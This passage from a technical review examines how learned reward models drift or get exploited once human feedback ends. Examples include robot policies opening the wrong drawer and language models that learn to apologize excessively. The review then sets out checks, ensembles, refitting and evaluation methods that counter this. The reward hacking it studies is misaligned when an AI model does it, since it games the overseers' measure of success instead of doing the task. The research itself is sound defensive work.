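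With the correct cube in the first position and the decoy in the second, the wrong stack therefore scored 0.67 and the right one 0.55. The researchers predicted that wrong stacks would become more common in this arrangement but not with the positions reversed. They also tested a mixture of near-red and blue decoys, with the correct cube in the first position. Stacking a blue decoy from the second position scored 0.17, so choosing the first position scored higher across the mixture as a whole.

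| Position of the correct cube | Decoy | Prediction for wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the two arrangements where wrong stacks disappeared, success rose to 88% and 84%. When the researchers rewarded only correct stacks in the first arrangement, wrong stacks disappeared there too. Training with the same frozen reward model could therefore succeed or fail depending on where the cubes stood.

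Based on these results, the person running the training can check the reward model beforehand by recording attempts by the starting policy, labeling each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scoring them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in these experiments, compared with 5,040 in a training run. On a real robot, someone can label the videos by hand.

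The check's prediction was correct in all nine experiments where Luo and colleagues applied it and trained the policy in full. They made seven of the predictions before training and the two main Robometer drawer predictions afterwards, so the stacking results are stronger evidence that the check can predict how training will turn out.

Choosing the right comparison takes some understanding of the policy. In the stacking task, wrong stacks should be compared with correct stacks, because the policy chooses between two positions. Comparing them with all attempts would have given a false alarm in the second arrangement, where wrong stacks scored 0.52 and the overall average was 0.34. The check covers only failures that someone thinks to label and that the starting policy already produces, so it can't reveal a trick the policy learns later.

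### Putting the other objects back

Training less would not have removed the problem, because wrong-drawer failures in the second set of drawer experiments rose steadily as the Robometer policies moved away from the starting policy. Luo and colleagues instead changed the images given to the reward model. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the eight images again and gave them to the same frozen Robometer. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer in its original position, so the robot got no reward for moving it.

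On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score for wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, much like training with the true reward. Wrong stacks disappeared in the stacking arrangement where they had reached 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the retrained drawer policies had wrong-drawer failures in 10.8% of trials, less than half the rate of the original Robometer policies.

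Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, reduced the drawer policy's successes from 88 to 25 of the 512 test attempts. Nearly all of the policy's successful attempts had also nudged another drawer, so they lost their reward.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore each object's position. It also prevents the reward model from detecting side effects. If a robot opens the correct drawer and knocks over a glass that the instruction doesn't mention, the new images show the glass standing. Detecting such effects requires a separate measurement.

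Labelled outcomes can also help correct the reward. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. In the second set of drawer experiments, training policies on this classifier alone raised their success rate by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. On a real robot, a person would have to provide the labels.

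### When the lighting changes

Real-robot systems often use a classifier to decide from camera images whether a task is finished. Engineers usually train it beforehand and then leave it fixed, so a new lamp or shadow can make it give the wrong reward. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept updating the classifier during training while a person confirmed successes.

In EvoHIL, an image becomes a positive example only if a person confirms it. Every other image becomes a provisional negative, even if the classifier classified it as a success and the robot received a reward. Suppose that under a new lamp, the classifier misclassifies a shadow as a box in its slot. If the classifier's own output counted as a positive label, the next version would repeat the mistake with more confidence. The robot would then return to the shadow more often and produce more false positives for training.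 EvoHIL instead treats those images as negatives, so training on them lowers the shadow's score.

The rule also turns some real successes into negative examples. The person may confirm too late, or the classifier may detect the success first and end the attempt. If confirmations are always correct, the classifier learns to predict

chance of confirmation = chance of success × chance that the person confirms a success

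If the person's attention depends on the scene, the classifier learns that dependence. Suppose one image is brightly lit and another is dim, and each is 90% likely to show a success, but the person confirms 90% of successes in bright light and only 45% in dim light. The classifier's ideal predictions are then 0.81 for the bright image and about 0.41 for the dim one, even though success is equally likely in both.

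Several safeguards slow the updates. The classifier gives a reward only when its prediction exceeds 0.95 on two consecutive images. A new version must exceed 92% balanced accuracy on held-out labels, and the system then moves the old network's weights only a tenth of the way towards the new ones. EvoHIL doesn't relabel old rewards in the replay buffer. This gives the critic a stable history, but any wrong rewards from an earlier classifier stay in the buffer.

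Zhang and colleagues tested the classifier on two real tasks, changing the scene twice during each. They measured how well it agreed with the person's confirmations. Confirmed and unconfirmed images had equal weight, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Updated classifier at the end | Fixed classifier after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing candy | About 96% | About 46% |
| Putting away a medicine box | About 91% | About 40% |

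The updated classifier fell to about 65% after one of the changes in the medicine-box task, then recovered. These figures are somewhat biased in its favour because the test images came from the same accumulated collection as its training data. They also come from one run per task, with unconfirmed successes counted as failures.

The robot's success rate is a more direct test. Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93% of candy pushes and 73% of medicine-box attempts, compared with 70% and 47% without the classifier updates. Each figure comes from a single selected policy, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the updated reward helped.

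EvoHIL's updates work only while someone is there to confirm successes. If the updates continued without that person, every new success would enter the data as a negative example, and the classifier could gradually learn that the robot never succeeds. The updates therefore have to stop when the confirmations do. The classifier is then fixed again, and the next change in lighting can cause it to make errors, as it did with the original.

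## Limiting drift when no new human labels arrive

After human labelling stops, developers can still limit how far the policy moves, lower the reward where the reward model is unsure, refit the reward model to the old labels, or let it learn from the policy's new behaviour. None of these methods adds new human judgement, so errors in the old labels can survive all of them.

### Holding the policy near a checkpoint

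The natural reference policy for a KL penalty is the checkpoint saved when human guidance ends, because the reward model learned from similar behaviour. KL divergence isn't useful for a policy that outputs a single action in each state, such as GUIDE's, but a penalty on the squared distance between old and new actions limits drift in a similar way.

The penalty works best against tricks that the checkpoint almost never performs. Suppose the checkpoint performs a trick once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise behaves normally. By the reweighting formula, the trick becomes as common as normal behaviour only if its learned reward is higher by β × ln(10,000), or about 9.2β. With a β of 0.1, the required difference is 0.92, nearly half the width of a rating scale from −1 to 1.

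The KL penalty gives much less protection against a wrong behaviour that is already common. Suppose a robot opens the right and wrong drawers equally often at the checkpoint, and the reward model scores the right one 0.7 and the wrong one 1.0. Under the best penalized policy, the robot opens the wrong drawer e^(0.3/β) times as often as the right one, which is 1.35 times for β = 1, 2.7 times for β = 0.3 and 20 times for β = 0.1. Raising β brings the ratio closer to 1 but never below it. The penalty depends on how common each behaviour was at the checkpoint, not on which drawer was right, so it slows the drift without correcting the reward.

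A strong penalty also prevents real improvement. Ackermann and colleagues trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model instead of people to judge the results. When the penalty measured distance from the original policy throughout training, the larger model rated the policy's summary above a reference summary 59.6% of the time. Replacing the reference policy with the current policy between stages of training, with the same frozen reward model, raised this to 67.5%. But updating the reference policy removes the limit on total drift, because the policy can move a little further from each new one. It is safer to update it only to a checkpoint that has done well on the true reward.

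Early stopping limits drift by ending the run. It requires regular checkpoints and a true score for each, so that one can go back to the best. The highest score is usually partly luck. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60% and each plays 100 test episodes, the highest score will average about 67%. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a second test on new episodes. Without true scores, one can only set a number of steps or a KL limit in advance, based on earlier runs of a similar task.

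### Accepting only updates that pass a test

One can test each update and discard those that make the policy worse, instead of stopping the whole run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*, tested this method on two sets of ten simulated robot tasks. In each round, they trained a candidate from the current policy and ran both on the same 200 newly drawn object placements. They kept the candidate only if its success rate was at least as high as the current policy's.

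The gate mattered most when the training method was poor. In one experiment, the policy learned to imitate its own successful attempts, which tended to make it worse. After six rounds on one set of tasks, average success fell from 60.2% to 58.0% with the gate and from 59.3% to 45.5% without it. In the worst of these runs without the gate, success fell to 1.2%, compared with 55.1% in the matching run with the gate.

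A test of 200 episodes catches large losses but misses some small ones. In these experiments, the measured difference between a candidate and the current policy had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. A candidate that is truly 3 points worse would therefore pass about one time in five, while one that is 10 points worse would almost never pass. Small losses can add up because the test compares each candidate only with the current policy. If ten successive candidates were each 3 points worse than the current policy, about two would pass, lowering success by about 6 points on average.

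A second comparison with the original checkpoint prevents this. Wang and colleagues also tried a looser gate that allowed a drop of up to 5 points in one round, but never to more than 5 points below the original policy. With a better training method, the looser gate did about as well as the strict one over twelve rounds.

A gate can miss damage to the policy. In one run, the policy's success rate in practice attempts fell from 58% to 32% in one round, then to 10% in the next, and was 3% by round 15, but the policy that the gate had kept still scored 64.5% on its test. The test probably couldn't detect the problem because it used the robot's most likely actions, whereas the robot chose its practice actions partly at random. By then, the practice attempts were providing little useful training data, and all but one of the later candidates failed the gate. A gate should therefore also test the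 policy with the partly random actions it uses during training.

The simulator supplied the success labels for both training and testing, so these policies had no wrong reward to exploit. A gate can also block reward hacking, but only if it uses a separate measure of success. A policy that exploits errors in the learned reward would easily pass a gate that used the same reward. On a real robot, a person might have to judge 400 attempts for each gate decision, 200 by each policy.

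### Making the reward cautious

If a simulator can put other objects back before scoring, as Luo and colleagues' simulator did, it can be used to correct the images that the reward model receives. A more general approach is to train several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree. This is the opposite of the exploration bonus used while a person is still labelling, which raises the reward where the models disagree.

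Such a group of models is called an ensemble. Its members can start from different random weights or learn from different samples of the labels. In this invented example, five reward models score three behaviours in the treasure maze. The spread is the standard deviation of the five scores for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Five predictions | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
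| Heading for the treasure | 0.60, 0.55, 0.65, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pressing into an unfamiliar corner | 0.90, 1.00, 0.20, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Exploring while the treasure is in view | 0.80, 0.78, 0.82, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

If the reward is the mean, the corner beats the treasure, even though one of the five models gives the corner only 0.20. Averaging removes an error only if the other models don't share it, as happened in McKinney and colleagues' two-room task. Using the minimum puts the treasure well ahead of the corner, but every score then comes from the most pessimistic model. Subtracting a multiple of the spread from the mean is a compromise, and here any multiple above about 0.4 puts the treasure ahead.

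All three rules give exploring the highest reward. Suppose the volunteer praised exploration early in the session, before the agent could find the treasure. All five models learned from those ratings, so their agreement looks like confidence. Adding more models trained on the same ratings would not help. A shared image encoder or a badly chosen delay correction can also cause every model to make the same error.

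Using the minimum can also discourage good behavior, because disagreement among the models shows only that the labels don't determine the right reward. If the agent found a real shortcut through an unfamiliar part of the maze, the models might disagree about it as much as they do about the corner, and the minimum would then discourage the shortcut.

The members also need a common scale. Comparisons don't determine the level of a reward, so one model's scores may be 1 point higher than another's everywhere even though both predict the same preferences. The spread would then be large even for familiar behaviour, and the minimum would nearly always come from the same model. Giving each model's scores the same mean and standard deviation on the recorded session avoids this.

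Ackermann and colleagues cite three language-model studies in which training on ensembles produced better policies, but they note that ensembles don't address distribution shift directly. In one of these studies, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Running five small networks takes little compute for a maze agent, but running five large language models may take more compute than training the policy.

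Ji and Chen's 50 reward models, one per volunteer, could also serve as an ensemble. Their disagreements would reflect differences of opinion as well as missing data, so a large spread would be harder to interpret. But an error would go unnoticed only if it were common among the volunteers.

### Refitting the reward model on old labels

Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model so that the labels most relevant to the current policy count most. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, multiplies the loss on each labelled pair by a weight:

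weight = [πₙ(A) / π₁(A)] × [πₙ(B) / π₁(B)]

A and B are the two replies in the pair, π₁ is the original policy's probability of writing a given reply, and πₙ is the current policy's. If the current policy is four times as likely as the original to write A and half as likely to write B, the pair's weight is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The method needs no new labels or replies.

In the earlier walking example, a linear model fitted to speeds between 0 and 0.5 had a slope of 1.5. If the agent now walks at speeds between 0.4 and 0.5, the weights emphasize the labelled examples in that range, and the slope falls to a more accurate 1.1. But once the agent walks faster than 0.5, there are no labelled examples to emphasize, so the model would still reward it for speeding up past 1, where the true reward starts to fall.

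The researchers refit the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They also moved the KL reference to the current policy and reset the critic and the optimizer. Refitting more often gave worse results, probably because each new critic started out inaccurate.

The table shows how often the larger reward model preferred the policy's output to the reference. That model had also supplied the training labels.

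| Task | Policy | Frozen reward model | Refitted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summarization | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summarization | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summarization | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia, 1 billion | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.1% | 69.5% |

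The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs. The gains are large for summarization but only about 3 points for chat. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, both labelled the training data and judged the summaries, the rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The whole procedure took 653 minutes instead of 549.

It's less clear how much of this comes from the weights. In the single-run comparison that started at 59.6%, moving the KL reference alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The remaining 4.2 points are about as large as the differences between some nearly identical runs. At three increasing weighting strengths, the win rates were 74.3%, 70.0% and 74.3%.

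The weights also could not vary much between pairs. The ratio of two probabilities for a whole reply can be enormous, so a few pairs could dominate the refitting. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues limited the ratios and raised them to the power 0.001. Even a pair that had become e^100 times less likely would keep about 90% of its weight. A run that moved the reference and refitted the reward model in the same way, but weighted all pairs equally, would settle whether the weights made a difference.

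To use this method after live human guidance, the system would have to save the probability of each action when the agent took it, because the policy changes throughout the session. GUIDE's policy outputs a single action, so the only usable probabilities would come from whatever random noise the system added for exploration. As with replies, the ratios multiply over the steps in a clip and can become extreme.

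### Learning from the policy's own outputs

The refitted reward model still learns only from old behaviour. Three methods from 2026 also update it on the policy's current behaviour, using another signal in place of human labels.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that trains the reward model on its own rankings of the policy's replies. The policy writes several replies to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies become the preferred and rejected replies in a new preference pair. An additional loss term pushes apart the scores of replies to the same prompt. The reward model also receives the policy's hidden states, the numbers its network computes internally while processing a reply, so the reward model's input changes as the policy changes. To save computation, R2M updates only the parts of the reward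 model that incorporate these hidden states and produce the score.

With an 8-billion-parameter policy, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, from 28.4% to 34.5%. On summarization, it raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference labels rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the label with a comparison to an expected score. In its method, SAVE, the reward model has a second output, the value anchor, which predicts the average score of the current policy's replies to a prompt. Replies that score above the anchor count as good and those below it as bad, and training moves their scores further from the anchor. At first, SAVE excludes replies that score within about 1.1 points of the anchor, but this margin shrinks to zero by the middle of training.

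SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. More training on existing preference data had raised it to 76.4%. A new policy trained with the improved reward model had a length-corrected win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% for one trained with the original model. Training took 29 hours instead of 26.

In Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, the signal comes partly from outside the reward model. The policy attempts tasks with a checkable result, such as changing a setting on a computer or finding an object in a text-based game. For each step, the reward model gives three separate judgements of +1 or −1. The policy's reward for the step is

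step reward = outcome + λ × average of the three judgements

The outcome is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and λ is normally 1. The reward for each judgement is the step reward multiplied by the judgement. Suppose an attempt fails and the three judgements of one step are +1, +1 and −1. Their average is 1/3, so the step reward is −2/3. The reward is then −2/3 for each positive judgement and 2/3 for the negative one, which trains the reward model to be more critical of such steps.

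RLAnything also makes tasks easier when the policy almost always fails and harder when it almost always succeeds. Otherwise, the reward model would learn mostly from one kind of outcome.

| What changed during training | Computer tasks | Text game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| Policy | 48.3% | 51.1% |
| Policy and reward model | 49.6% | 55.6% |
| Policy, reward model and tasks | 52.1% | 60.2% |

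Updating the reward model added 1.3 points on the computer tasks and 4.5 in the game. In another test, Wang and colleagues found that a policy trained only on the step judgements of a reward model already improved this way did better than one trained only on the outcomes. This resembles training after human feedback stops, except that checkable outcomes had already helped to train the reward model.

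### Can the loop confirm its own errors?

A reward model trained on its own labels can reinforce its own errors. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly, which led the policy to apologize until training collapsed. If such a model ranks the policy's replies and is then trained on those rankings, an apologetic reply will often come first, and the training will raise its score further.

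Self-labelling can still help if most of the model's rankings are right and its errors are random, because training on many rankings averages those errors out. Two of the studies tested this with controls. The middle column of results shows what happened when the reward model learned from its own highest and lowest scores, without R2M's hidden states or SAVE's anchor.

| Measure | Frozen reward model | Trained on its own rankings | Full method |
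|---|---|---|---|
| R2M, chat win rate | 28.4% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| R2M, summarization win rate | 75.3% | 66.9% | 81.6% |
| SAVE, reward model accuracy | 76.0% | 76.1% | 77.3% |

Self-ranking alone helped with chat, barely changed the reward model's accuracy in the SAVE experiments, and hurt summarization. Self-ranking may not have caused the drop in summarization, since a control with extra training on preference labels also fell, to 67.3%.

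Huang and colleagues argue that pushing scores apart doesn't create false differences, because in their analysis equally good replies differ in score only through random noise with an average of zero, so the effects cancel out over many replies. Their argument doesn't cover a consistent preference for apologies or length, which always shifts scores in the same direction. The formula also divides the scores by their spread within each group, so a difference of 0.001 can have the same effect as a difference of 1.

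The gain in held-out accuracy is stronger evidence, because it shows that R2M did more than confirm old errors on the kinds of replies in the test. But R2M's gains were smaller in Wang and colleagues' SAVE experiments. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, it raised the length-corrected win rate from 51.7% to 52.0%. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, it raised that rate from 16.3% to 17.5%, but the uncorrected rate fell from 24.4% to 21.1%.

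SAVE's anchor can keep the policy from learning to prefer one correct answer over another. When asked for the topic of a passage, the policy gave two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which the reward model scored 7.469 and 7.719. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers would have trained the policy to prefer the second. Both scores were above the anchor of 5.375, so SAVE counted both answers as good.

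A learned anchor also did much better than the actual average of each group's scores, which lowered accuracy to 68.6%. The drop probably happened because some replies always score below their group's average, even if all of them are good.

But the anchor comes from the same reward model. If that model mistakenly scores an apology 8 and the anchor is 5, SAVE counts the apology as good, and the margin doesn't exclude it because the score is well above the anchor. Wang and colleagues argue that a policy seeking reward finds replies that the reward model misjudges, which makes those replies informative. That explains how the loop finds errors but not how it would label them correctly. They evaluated SAVE with automatic benchmarks and AI judges, and they acknowledge that human preference studies would give stronger evidence.

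RLAnything answers the objection better because a failed task can contradict the reward model. Even so, if all three judgements of a step are +1 and the attempt fails, the step reward is −1 + 1 = 0, so each judgement receives zero reward. This may be right, since a failed attempt can contain good steps, but it also leaves a unanimous error uncorrected. With a λ of 4, two positive judgements out of three would outweigh the failure, giving a step reward of 1/3. When Wang and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 4 for training the reward model, its accuracy at predicting outcomes fell from 62.4% to 60.2%, but its accuracy at judging single steps, measured against a stronger model, rose from 55.5% to 57.4%.

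The treasure maze could use a similar scheme because the game records whether the agent reached the treasure. The scheme would not help with anything only the volunteer could judge, such as whether the agent searched sensibly. Where no outside check exists, it is safer to follow EvoHIL's rule of never treating the model's own output as a positive label.

### Calling a person back

The clearest reason to resume collecting human feedback is that the learned reward keeps rising while the true score stalls or falls. If the true score is hard to measure, other signs can show when to measure it: the ensemble disagrees more about current behaviour than about the recorded session, the learned reward exceeds anything the model predicted for that session, several updates fail in a row, or practice success drops as it did when the robot gate missed the decline. Agreement within an ensemble does not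 justify skipping the measurement, because the members may share an error.

The person should first see the current policy's highest-scoring attempts, since training is making these more common. Each should appear beside a known success from the guidance phase. If the reward model scores the new attempt higher but the person prefers the old one, the label corrects the ranking that is causing the drift. A comparison with an obvious failure would reveal much less, as Luo and colleagues' drawer task showed.

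The person should also see some attempts chosen at random, in case the reward model gives similar scores to good and bad behaviour. If 5% of attempts contain a particular fault, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Bewley and Lecue's evaluator made about 600 comparisons in an hour, so 60 would take about six minutes. If the person's standards have changed since the first session, showing old and new clips side by side keeps that change from distorting the labels.

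A few new labels will have little effect if they count no more than the old ones. Ten minutes of maze ratings produce 10,755 distinct pairs, so 60 new comparisons would make up about 0.6% of the data. Giving each new label a weight of 50 would raise their share to about 22%, but a mistaken label would also count 50 times. The person should therefore judge the most important pairs twice, and some new labels should stay out of training to test the repaired model.

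The evidence that late labels help is encouraging but indirect. Later labels corrected mistakes in Bewley and Lecue's reward models, and Ibarz and colleagues' agents recovered from drops while feedback continued. But in both cases the labels arrived during training, before a long period without feedback. None of the studies described here let an agent drift on a frozen reward model and then measured how few new human labels would repair the agent's behavior.

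An overoptimized policy may not recover after its reward model is repaired. Wolf and colleagues found that such policies did not recover even with new reward models, but restarted policies improved. After a repair, it is safest to relabel the replay buffer and restart the policy from the checkpoint saved at the switch. The restarted policy may exploit a different flaw in the reward model, so the human labeler should be available for another short round of labels.

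## Measuring a post-guidance phase over time

A rising learned reward doesn't show that a post-guidance phase is working, because the agent is trained to increase that reward. The experimenter has to decide how to measure success, what to compare the agent with, when to test it and how many runs to do before the phase starts, because choices made after seeing the results tend to favour whichever method already looks best.

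### Choose a measure that doesn't depend on the reward model

In the treasure maze, the game records whether the agent reached the treasure and how many steps it took. Both are worth keeping because an agent can keep succeeding but get slower. A simulator can also supply the positions of objects, as in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments. They confirmed that wrong-drawer failures increased at every movement threshold from 5 to 40 mm, not only at the 20 mm they had chosen. This check is useful because a result can depend on the choice of threshold.

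The tests need starting conditions that the agent hasn't trained on, as in GUIDE. *SeekJudge* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, shows why training scores are a poor substitute. Policies trained on a rule-based reward had the highest success rate during training, when the same rules defined success. In the final tests, policies trained with a learned judge scored 3.3 points higher on average, about 2.9 times the standard error.

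When no game or simulator can supply a score, people have to rate recorded attempts. They shouldn't know which checkpoint or method a clip comes from, because raters who expect improvement may see it where there is none. Mixing in some clips from the guidance phase will show whether the raters' standards have changed. Four methods with six checkpoints each and 20 clips per checkpoint make 480 clips, which take two hours to watch at 15 seconds each. Raters can also give partial credit, as they did for 250 robot attempts in *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026), so that nearly opening a drawer counts for more than never touching it.

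Language-model researchers often use a second reward model as the judge. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes the gap between the two models' scores as a measure of overoptimization. The gap is meaningful only if both scores are on the same scale. Raychev and colleagues fitted a separate set of ratings for each judge, so a policy rated 900 by one judge and 700 by another isn't necessarily exploiting the first judge's errors.

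### Start every comparison from the same checkpoint

Several copies of the agent should continue training from the checkpoint saved at the switch, each with a different reward, to isolate the learned reward's effect. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Training after the switch | Success after 50 minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Game's reward alone | 55% |
| Game's reward plus learned reward | 62% |
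| Game's reward plus expert-written reward | 70% |

The agent with the learned reward gained 22 points, but it would have gained 15 from the game's reward alone, so the learned reward added 7. Without the second row, all 22 points would seem to come from the learned reward. The last row shows how much room for improvement was left, which matters because a learned reward may add little either because it is poor or because there was little left to gain.

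Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, turn such a comparison into one number, the normalised drop ratio:

ratio = (score with learned reward − starting score) / (score with true reward − starting score)

If the expert-written reward is treated as the true one, the ratio here is 22 / 30, or 0.73. Because every trained copy also received the game's reward, measuring both gains from the 55% row is more informative and gives 7 / 15, or 0.47. The ratio becomes unreliable when the true reward produces only a small gain. It can also exceed 1, because an expert-written reward isn't always the best one to train on, as results with Pref-GUIDE Voting showed in the navigation games.

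A good ratio can hide a harmful change. Robometer's ratio in Luo and colleagues' main drawer experiment was also 0.73, but its policies had learned to open the wrong drawer much more often. The same four-way comparison should therefore cover each kind of failure.

All the copies need the same number of training steps, the same replay buffer and equal effort in choosing settings. If someone tries ten learning rates for the learned reward and one for the others, part of the learned reward's lead may come from the extra tuning. A relearning test is a useful addition, but it measures whether the learned reward can train a new policy from scratch, and the result may not hold for the original agent. In Atari and HalfCheetah, new agents could fail on reward models that had worked well for the original agents.

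### Test on a schedule

The first test should take place when human feedback stops, and the next ones soon after. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that the true reward often rises only for an initial period. Two widely spaced tests could therefore miss both the rise and the fall.

Ji and Chen tested their agents every minute in Bowling and every two minutes in the navigation games. Testing every two minutes for 50 minutes takes 26 tests, including the one at the switch. With 100 episodes per test and up to 30 decisions per episode, testing one agent can take 78,000 decisions, compared with about 6,000 for training. A simulator can run these tests faster than real time, but a robot can't, so a robot study may be limited to five or six checkpoints.

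Every policy that is tested should also be saved. Raychev and colleagues scored their policies every 10 training steps, but the training script they kept saves the weights only every 50. In five of their six best combinations of judge and policy, the highest score came at a step between two saves, so anyone who wanted that policy would have had to use one from a nearby save.

### What each summary hides

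Two invented runs start and end at the same success rate.

| Minutes after the switch | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 46% | 62% |
| 20 | 52% | 75% |
| 30 | 56% | 72% |
| 40 | 59% | 66% |
| 50 | 60% | 60% |

These runs would look equal in a report that gave only the final score. But run A is still improving slowly, while run B has lost 15 points since its peak and is falling by 6 points every ten minutes. Run A is preferable if the agent will train for another hour, but run B is preferable if training can stop at minute 20.

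B has the higher best score, 75% to A's 60%, but the best score doesn't reflect the decline. The average success rate over the phase, which is the area under the curve divided by the length of the run, is 52.6% for A and 65.0% for B. This average is the right summary if the agent does useful work while it trains, but it doesn't reflect the order of the scores. If run B went through the same scores in reverse, it would have the same average and end at 40%.

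The drop from peak to final score measures the decline directly. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with judges that answered immediately lost an average of 60 rating points from their peak, while those trained with judges that reasoned first lost 130. The drop should be reported with the final score, because an agent that never improves can also have a small drop.

An average also doesn't show how much scores vary between agents. If 50 agents average 60%, all of them may be at 60%, or half may be at 90% and half at 30%. Ji and Chen therefore also plotted milestone curves, which show the share of evaluators whose agents reached a given score by a given time. With a milestone of 70%, that share would be 0% in the first case and 50% in the second. Voting had the largest share in all three games at the times they plotted, so its higher average didn't come from a few exceptional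 agents. For someone with a single evaluator, this share is more useful than the average because it estimates the chance that their agent will be good enough.

A curve showing the share of agents that have ever reached a milestone score can't fall, even if every agent later gets worse. It is safer to plot the share scoring at or above the milestone at each time, which also reduces the effect of lucky tests. An agent with a constant true success rate of 60% has only a 2.5% chance of scoring 70% or more in any one test of 100 episodes, but a 48% chance of doing so at least once in 26 tests.

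### The best checkpoint is chosen with hindsight

The same luck inflates the best score. Over those 26 tests, the unchanged agent would typically appear to peak at about 70% and then lose 10 points. Retesting on new episodes corrects this, as it does in early stopping. Raychev and colleagues also report the average of each run's five best scores, which depends less on a single lucky test.

Even with retesting, someone has to know the true score at every checkpoint to pick minute 20 of run B as the best. People usually train on a learned reward because true scores are scarce, so in real use an operator may have no way to tell that minute 20 was the time to stop. The operator would have chosen a stopping time in advance and might have got 62% or 66%. Choosing by the learned reward could be even worse, because that reward may keep rising until minute 50.

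*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language-model rewards, reports the best intermediate checkpoint from reinforcement-learning runs across a range of settings. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much a reward model could help under good conditions, but it overestimates what a user would get without running the same tests.

A fairer method is to set a stopping rule using some runs and score it on others. With 50 evaluators, one could find the stopping time that works best for 49 of them, apply it to the fiftieth evaluator's agent, and repeat this for each person. If the user will have a few true scores during the phase, the rule can use them too, but the report should include the effort of collecting them.

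### How many episodes, runs and people

A measured success rate of 60% over 100 episodes has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error, of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049

or about 5 points. The 95% interval extends about twice as far, so the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. For the difference between two agents tested this way, the interval is about 14 points either way. Reducing the uncertainty of a single rate to 3 points would take about 1,000 episodes.

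Testing both agents from the same starting conditions often makes the comparison more precise, because hard mazes are then hard for both. Suppose that in 100 shared mazes, only the first agent succeeds in 15, only the second succeeds in 5, and the results match in the rest. The first agent's success rate is 10 points higher, with an interval of about 8.5 points either way. With separate mazes, success rates of 70% and 60% would give the same difference, but the interval would be about 13 points either way, too wide to rule out chance. Luo and colleagues used the same starting conditions to compare their drawer policies.

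More test episodes only make the score of one trained agent more precise. Training the same agent again with a different random seed, the number that fixes its random choices, gives a different result, and so does guidance from a different person. Suppose that results vary with a standard deviation of 12 points between evaluators and 8 points between runs for the same evaluator. With 100 episodes per run, the standard error of the average is the square root of

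12² / evaluators + (8² + 4.9²) / runs

| Evaluators | Total runs | Episodes per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 2.2 points |
| 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 12.1 points |

Running ten times as many test episodes hardly changes the result, but using ten people instead of 50 nearly doubles the error. The last row could describe one person's agents very precisely but would be weak evidence about other people's.

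In Pref-GUIDE Voting, the agents share a reward model, so 50 evaluators don't provide 50 independent runs. Suppose that switching to a model built from another 50 volunteers would typically move every agent's score up or down together by 6 points. This would add 6² to the variance of the average, however many agents share the model, and raise the standard error from 2.2 to 6.4 points, about what seven independent agents would give. The 50 agents' scores still measure how well this particular reward model works. To measure how well the method works, one could divide the volunteers into five groups, build a reward model from each, and test each model on agents guided by people from the other groups.

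The number of training runs also limits how small the p-value from a permutation test can be. The p-value is the share of all possible assignments of runs to the two rewards that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Ten runs can be assigned five to each reward in 252 ways, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 / 252, or 0.008. Luo and colleagues report this value for the extra wrong-drawer failures under Robometer. With three runs per reward there are only 20 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1, however large the difference is.

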